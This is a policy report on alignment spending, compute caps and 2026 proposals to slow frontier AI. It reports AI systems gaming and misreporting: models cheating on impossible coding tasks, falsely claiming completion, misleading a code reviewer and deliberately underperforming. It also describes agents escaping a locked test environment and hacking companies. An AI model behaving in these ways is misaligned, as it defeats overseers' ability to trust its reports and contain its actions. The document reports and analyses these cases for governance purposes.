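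Many alignment problems have no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one, and combine many findings into an overall judgment. People often get these judgments wrong. In most sciences later experiments expose the mistake, but a company that wrongly judges a very powerful system to be safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

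Combining the evidence is harder than it looks. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always clear a safe model and would wrongly clear a dangerous one 20 percent of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about

0.2^10 = 1 in 10 million

Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption about how models work, that it has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that all ten would clear any model if it were false. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 9 percent. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such a mistake because the copies have the same training.

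Training can also teach agents to produce work that merely looks right to people. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, to check the agents' code and confirm suspected cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models. A 2025 Anthropic study that Bowkis and colleagues cite had already found that automated researchers can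 subtly do worse work than they are capable of.

Although more compute would do little for a team that can't tell whether its answer is right, it would help with some alignment research. For example, a fault that shows up only after two days of continuous work takes about 100 times as long to test as one that shows up in half an hour, so a team with few chips could try far fewer ideas.

### Whether money is moving toward alignment

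Alignment compute can grow quickly while its share of total compute shrinks. If a company doubles its alignment compute every year but quadruples its total, the share halves each year, so a 20 percent share falls to 5 percent in two years. At the rate OpenAI grew in 2024 and 2025, its alignment compute had to quadruple every year to keep the same share.

No frontier developer publishes the figures needed to calculate that share. Published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus don't show how much of the company's research compute, roughly $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, went to alignment. Friar's description of how OpenAI uses its compute covers research, products and revenue but gives no figure for safety. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use don't list safety separately either.

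Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists another agent that fixes safety failures with little human help, and a set of 56 models with hidden faults for testing detection methods. But published experiments are little evidence of how much Anthropic spends on alignment. At $6.5 billion in half a year, its research compute costs about $400 a second, so the $18,000 April experiment equals less than a minute of that spending. Anthropic may spend far more on alignment inside its ordinary training runs, where outsiders can't see it.

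Public and philanthropic programs are small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, with £15 million in July 2025. Contributions from OpenAI and others had brought the fund to £27 million, or about $36 million, by February 2026. That is about what Anthropic spends on research compute in a day, and grant recipients will spend it over a much longer period. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to give about $40 million for technical AI safety research.

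The largest pledges that could fund alignment also cover other causes. In October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they have not publicly set aside any of it for alignment. There is no published figure for how much of Anthropic's $2.0 billion in matched employee donations will reach alignment researchers.

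The claim that investment is shifting toward alignment is therefore unproven. The amount of alignment research is very probably growing, but its share of compute seems more likely to be falling than rising because total compute is growing so fast, unless developers have been deliberately protecting that share.

### Why each company has a reason to spend less

By Friar's figures, OpenAI earned about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt of compute in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. If so, the 0.04 GW promised to alignment could have earned about $400 million a year from customers, which was a fifth of OpenAI's revenue in 2023 but only 2 percent by the end of 2025. Relative to revenue, the promise was most expensive to keep in its first year, when managers were turning down the team's requests.

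Competition makes the temptation stronger. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year and spend part of their compute on safety. A company that moves this compute to building better models takes $3 billion of profit from its rival. The move also adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost each company $40 billion, so each expects to lose another $2 billion. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

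| | B keeps its safety compute | B moves it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safety compute | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 11 |
| A moves it | A 11, B 5 | A 6, B 6 |

A and B each earn $1 billion more by moving their compute, whatever the other does. Both therefore move it and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if neither had. These figures leave out the harm to everyone else. If an accident would also cost the public $1 trillion, each move adds $50 billion a year to the public's expected losses, and neither company has a financial reason to take that into account.

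The usual reply is that safety work also makes products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also made chatbots far more useful. Customers will pay for a model that invents fewer facts or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In the example, each company would keep its safety compute if the work added more than $1 billion to its annual profit.

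This is a good reply for faults that customers notice. It is much weaker for the dangers the Superalignment team studied, which would appear only in systems more capable than any on sale. Altman and Brockman preferred testing models under development, as one would expect from a company that funds safety work mainly where it helps the next product, although they may also have thought this was the better way to do research.

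### A required minimum and other remedies

A law could require every frontier developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to alignment. In the example, neither company could then gain by cutting its safety work, and both would earn $10 billion. At the end of 2025, a 5 percent minimum would have required OpenAI to devote about 87,000 H100-equivalents to alignment, four times what it promised in 2023 on the most generous reading of that promise as a fixed amount.

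A regulator would have to word such a requirement far more carefully than OpenAI worded its promise, specifying whether the share applies to chips ordered or chips running, over what period, and what work counts. Companies would be tempted to relabel product testing they would have done anyway as alignment work. Chip-hours are also a poor measure of research, since an agent that reruns the same method to try to get a better score also uses up the budget.

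A rule could instead require results, such as passing set tests before release. That avoids arguments about what counts as alignment spending, but it works only where good tests exist. A spending minimum is most useful for problems that have no tests yet, because part of the money can go toward developing those tests.

Companies could also give a safety team control of its own chips. The Superalignment team had to compete for capacity every quarter, and the executives who decided on its requests were also responsible for products. If the team had been given its own capacity for four years, it would not have needed their approval. But later management could take that capacity back unless a contract or an independent trustee prevented it.

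Publishing the share of compute spent on alignment would cost almost nothing and would let investors, employees and governments see whether a company had kept its promise. It would not remove the gain from spending less on alignment, but making companies pay for more of the harm they cause could. In the example, moving the compute is no longer worthwhile if an accident would cost the company more than $60 billion, because 5 percent of $60 billion equals the $3 billion gain. Liability works less well for the worst accidents because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

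A national minimum for safety compute would not bind foreign rivals. If only company A has to keep its safety compute, B will move its own away from safety, and A will earn $5 billion instead of the $6 billion it would earn with no rule. A developer might therefore support a minimum that covers its rivals and lobby hard against one that does not.

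## Plans to slow AI development by controlling compute

A national rule can let foreign developers take the lead, and a company that slows down alone can lose its customers. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies began asking governments to help with both problems. An open letter of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than 1,200 employees had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and 1,324 had signed by August 2, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison 2026).

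The letter did not specify how to slow AI development. Most later plans restrict what companies may do with their models, and only a few restrict compute.

### From an open letter to draft laws

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited that incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors as reasons to slow down. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

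The September plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

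*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation to slow AI development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

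By early December, Congress had three major AI bills, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), goes furthest. It would let the regulator require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to development. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that earlier Senate proposals included a "kill switch" bill and a ban on superintelligence, but that senators expected none of them to move soon.

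Two plans would limit compute directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers use at most 15 percent of their compute for research that makes models more capable. A California bill, SB 27, would set a similar cap from April 2027, though its sponsors have not yet chosen the percentage. The bill would also set a waiting period like Amodei's.

| Plan | Main restriction | Does it limit compute? |
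|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None yet | Not specified |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators, agreed limits on the speed of progress | No |
| Amodei, November | Wait of 60 to 90 days, government power to block training | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluations, power to block dangerous models | No |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety standards, limits on capability growth or inputs | Possibly, since compute is an input |
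| Larsen and Dean, November | 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Yes |
| California's SB 27 | Cap on research compute, waiting period | Yes |

### Why compute is the usual lever

Governments can find chips, count them and block their sale. Gupta and Reddie point out that agencies can apply compute rules to a shipment or a building, but can hardly measure a developer's intentions or how someone will use a model. A gigawatt of chips is also easier to detect than a better algorithm, which fits in a file, because the chips need a site that satellites can photograph. The chips also pass through the supply chain chokepoints that make export controls possible.

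Detection works much better for a developer's whole fleet than for a single training run. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 calculations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on H100s that run at 40 percent of their peak speed. It needs

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) = 29,000 chips

With hardware like Stargate Abilene's, that takes about 24 MW, a fortieth of the power of the largest AI data center. A site that size looks like any other data center. Even at a huge site, satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so a regulator also needs information from inside the company.

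### Training thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 calculations and treated models above it as potential security risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, SB 27 and a bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 all use a threshold of 10^25.

A developer no longer has to be a large company to cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, that takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would have cost $19 million at the October 2026 rental price. OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have done it in about four hours. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of a compute threshold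 used alone. SB 27 largely avoids the problem because its cap applies only to developers that also spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

A fixed compute threshold can also exempt dangerous models. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they advised one of its co-sponsors, but they warn that companies could do their research with models just under the 10^25 threshold. Algorithms have improved so quickly that a new model just below it may outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. Lifland and colleagues want the exemption removed or revised.

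### Reports on how companies use their chips

California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The lawmakers behind these laws consider this insufficient and urged the companies to slow down together in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

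No developer yet publishes an audited account of its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs one, including plans that never mention compute. Without one, for example, a company could claim to be observing a 90-day wait while its newest model did research on unmonitored chips.

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could account for its use of compute. The company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities research or something else. It could publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. An independent auditor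 would check them.

Classification is the weak point, because a technique that makes a model more honest can also make it more capable. Larsen and Dean count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, which may discourage useful safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), an earlier proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, would instead require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used that compute for product research would then give the results to its rivals.

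Larsen and Dean concede in their full proposal that the basic method is too easy to cheat, but they estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company capped at 15 percent could use 21 percent, or 40 percent more than allowed. SB 27 would do worse at first, because independent checks of companies' reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

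### Chip location checks and international verification

A location check relies on the speed of light, which is 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and gets an answer within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. The chip also needs a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

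The check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing, and it cannot locate chips that never respond. In the United States, it was still only a proposal at the start of December 2026. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, which aims to require such checks on exported chips.

International verification has advanced even less. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither country can inspect the other's data centers. Inspectors would also lack a reliable count of existing chips. Smuggling may have doubled China's stock, so a declaration that omitted smuggled chips could report only half the total. New chips would be easier to track because so few factories make them, although China would have to let inspectors into its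 own factories.

### How much time the plans would gain

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of Amodei's waiting period using a model of how AI speeds up its own development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. Postponing one training run by six weeks while research continued would cause a delay of only two or three days.

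These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, campaigns for a much longer slowdown. But the order of the results is plausible, because postponing a training run doesn't affect most of the research.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, so the cap cuts that research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, research compute is back at its old level after

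ln 4.3 / ln 4 = 1.05 years

After that it grows as fast as before. A fixed cap therefore causes only a one-time delay, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to gain more time. By the same formula, a company that cheated to get from 15 to 21 percent would recover about three months.

A cap has a financial advantage over a pause because a developer with take-or-pay contracts, such as Anthropic, could use its reserved chips to serve customers instead of paying for them to sit idle. Prices would fall if every developer did this, but in a shortage plenty of customers are waiting.

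Timing could matter as much as the size of the delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed, so if it passed in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that fully automates AI research in 2027. They may well be wrong, but a law meant to prevent uncontrolled automation of research would be of little use if that happened before it took effect.

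### How many years a compute lead is worth

Supporters of pacing often argue that the United States can afford it because of its lead in compute, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, and the rival's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R, so the lead in years is

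t = ln R / ln g

A tenfold lead in compute would last 2.1 years if the leader's compute stayed constant and its rival's tripled each year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China at 9 to 1, which would last two years at the same growth rate. An error in this ratio matters little because the time depends on its logarithm, so even a 5 to 1 lead would last about a year and a half. The growth rate matters more. If export controls held China to a doubling each year, a 9 to 1 lead would last 3.2 years.

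Epoch AI found, however, that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Parrack likewise puts the American lead in research at a few months. If compute alone determined ability and it tripled every year, a four-month lag would mean that the leader had only 1.4 times as much compute.

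Most of the difference disappears once the formula includes what it leaves out:

| Comparison | R | g | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American and Chinese compute | 9 | 3 | 2 years |
| A leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | 3 | 1.1 years |
| The same labs, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 3.5 | 9 | 7 months |
| Measured lag of open-weight models | – | – | 4 months |

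Individual labs, not countries, train models, so the relevant ratio is the one between labs, which Parrack puts at about 3.5. Better algorithms then let the rival do more with each chip. Thompson and colleagues cite a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, or threefold a year, which raises the rival's effective growth from threefold to ninefold a year.

Copying probably explains much of the rest. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a better model's answers and so avoids repeating much of the original research. The leader also uses many of its chips to serve customers rather than to extend its research lead. However, the four-month figure covers only published models, so the real lag is longer if American companies withhold their best models.

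A rival government could shorten the lead further by pooling its companies' chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined owned, not counting smuggled chips. If those companies had pooled their chips, OpenAI's lead would have been about six months. If smuggling had doubled the Chinese total, OpenAI would have had no lead.

### Whether the lead buys time for safety

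The extra year or two that Amodei wants is several times longer than the measured lag between American and Chinese models. If American developers stopped improving their models and Chinese developers continued at their current pace, China would catch up in well under a year.

Parrack replies that the United States could lose its lead in models and win it back. By Parrack's estimate, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good AI. A lab that had fallen four months behind would then gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and catch up in

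4 / 0.9 = 4.4 months

But at that point the rival would have better automated researchers, and if AI was already doing most of the research, this advantage could outweigh its shortage of chips. Relying on the argument is reasonable for a slowdown of a few months but much riskier for one of two years.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer new algorithms to steal. They are probably right, and if so, China's measured lag understates how long it would need to match US models without American help. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

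Theft of a finished model is a bigger problem because it could erase the lead overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study which found that frontier labs would struggle to protect themselves against a state. He argues that pacing would give them time to improve security. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, so the country with nine times the compute could run far more copies.

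Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years rather than one or two. If so, the compute lead is too short under any estimate. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two positions differ mainly over how hard alignment is, which calculations about chips cannot settle.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

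Gupta and Reddie call it a mistake to assume that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute that went into it. They cite the small models that Ukraine's forces use and a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun, which researchers used to train a system to recognize radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a system needs little compute, so a compute threshold would miss it. A threshold would also cover large models unrelated to weapons. Gupta and Reddie would instead regulate systems according to what they can do, using tests that officials keep up to date.

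The criticism is convincing for military AI in general. It is weaker against the pacing plans, which are mainly concerned with losing control of systems that improve themselves. Those systems need a great deal of compute, at least for now, and there are few good tests for loss of control. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, for example by keeping the chance of existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month (about 11 percent a year), but they admit that such estimates are subjective.

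More efficient algorithms are a harder problem for a compute cap. If automated researchers can make progress by thinking instead of running experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, a company needs fewer chips for experiments. SB 27 partly deals with this by counting the compute used for AI research agents as well as for experiments. Each agent would still get more efficient, so the cap would have to be lowered regularly to keep the same effect.

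### Who would gain from a slowdown

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not have so much influence over the speed of a race his company is winning. Anthropic's lobbying gave critics more reason for suspicion. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's draft bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release.

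Amodei's November plan addresses part of this criticism. It would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and it would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the law. A separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). That could block much of SB 27.

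The form of a cap also affects which companies benefit. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with three times as much compute as its rival would still have three times as much for research. The largest companies would also have the most chips left over to serve customers. Capping every company at the same number of chips would remove the leaders' advantage, and they would presumably fight it much harder. Gupta and Reddie add that large companies can afford audits and secure facilities more easily than small ones, though a rule that applies only above $1 billion of spending avoids most of that problem.

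Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American lab matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else, including the military. If four American labs matched it, the United States would still have 14 times as much. This gives American officials a good reason to think their country can spare the compute for pacing, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to refuse a deal that freezes research and leaves each side with the chips it has. A lasting agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as more chips, subject to inspection, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place.
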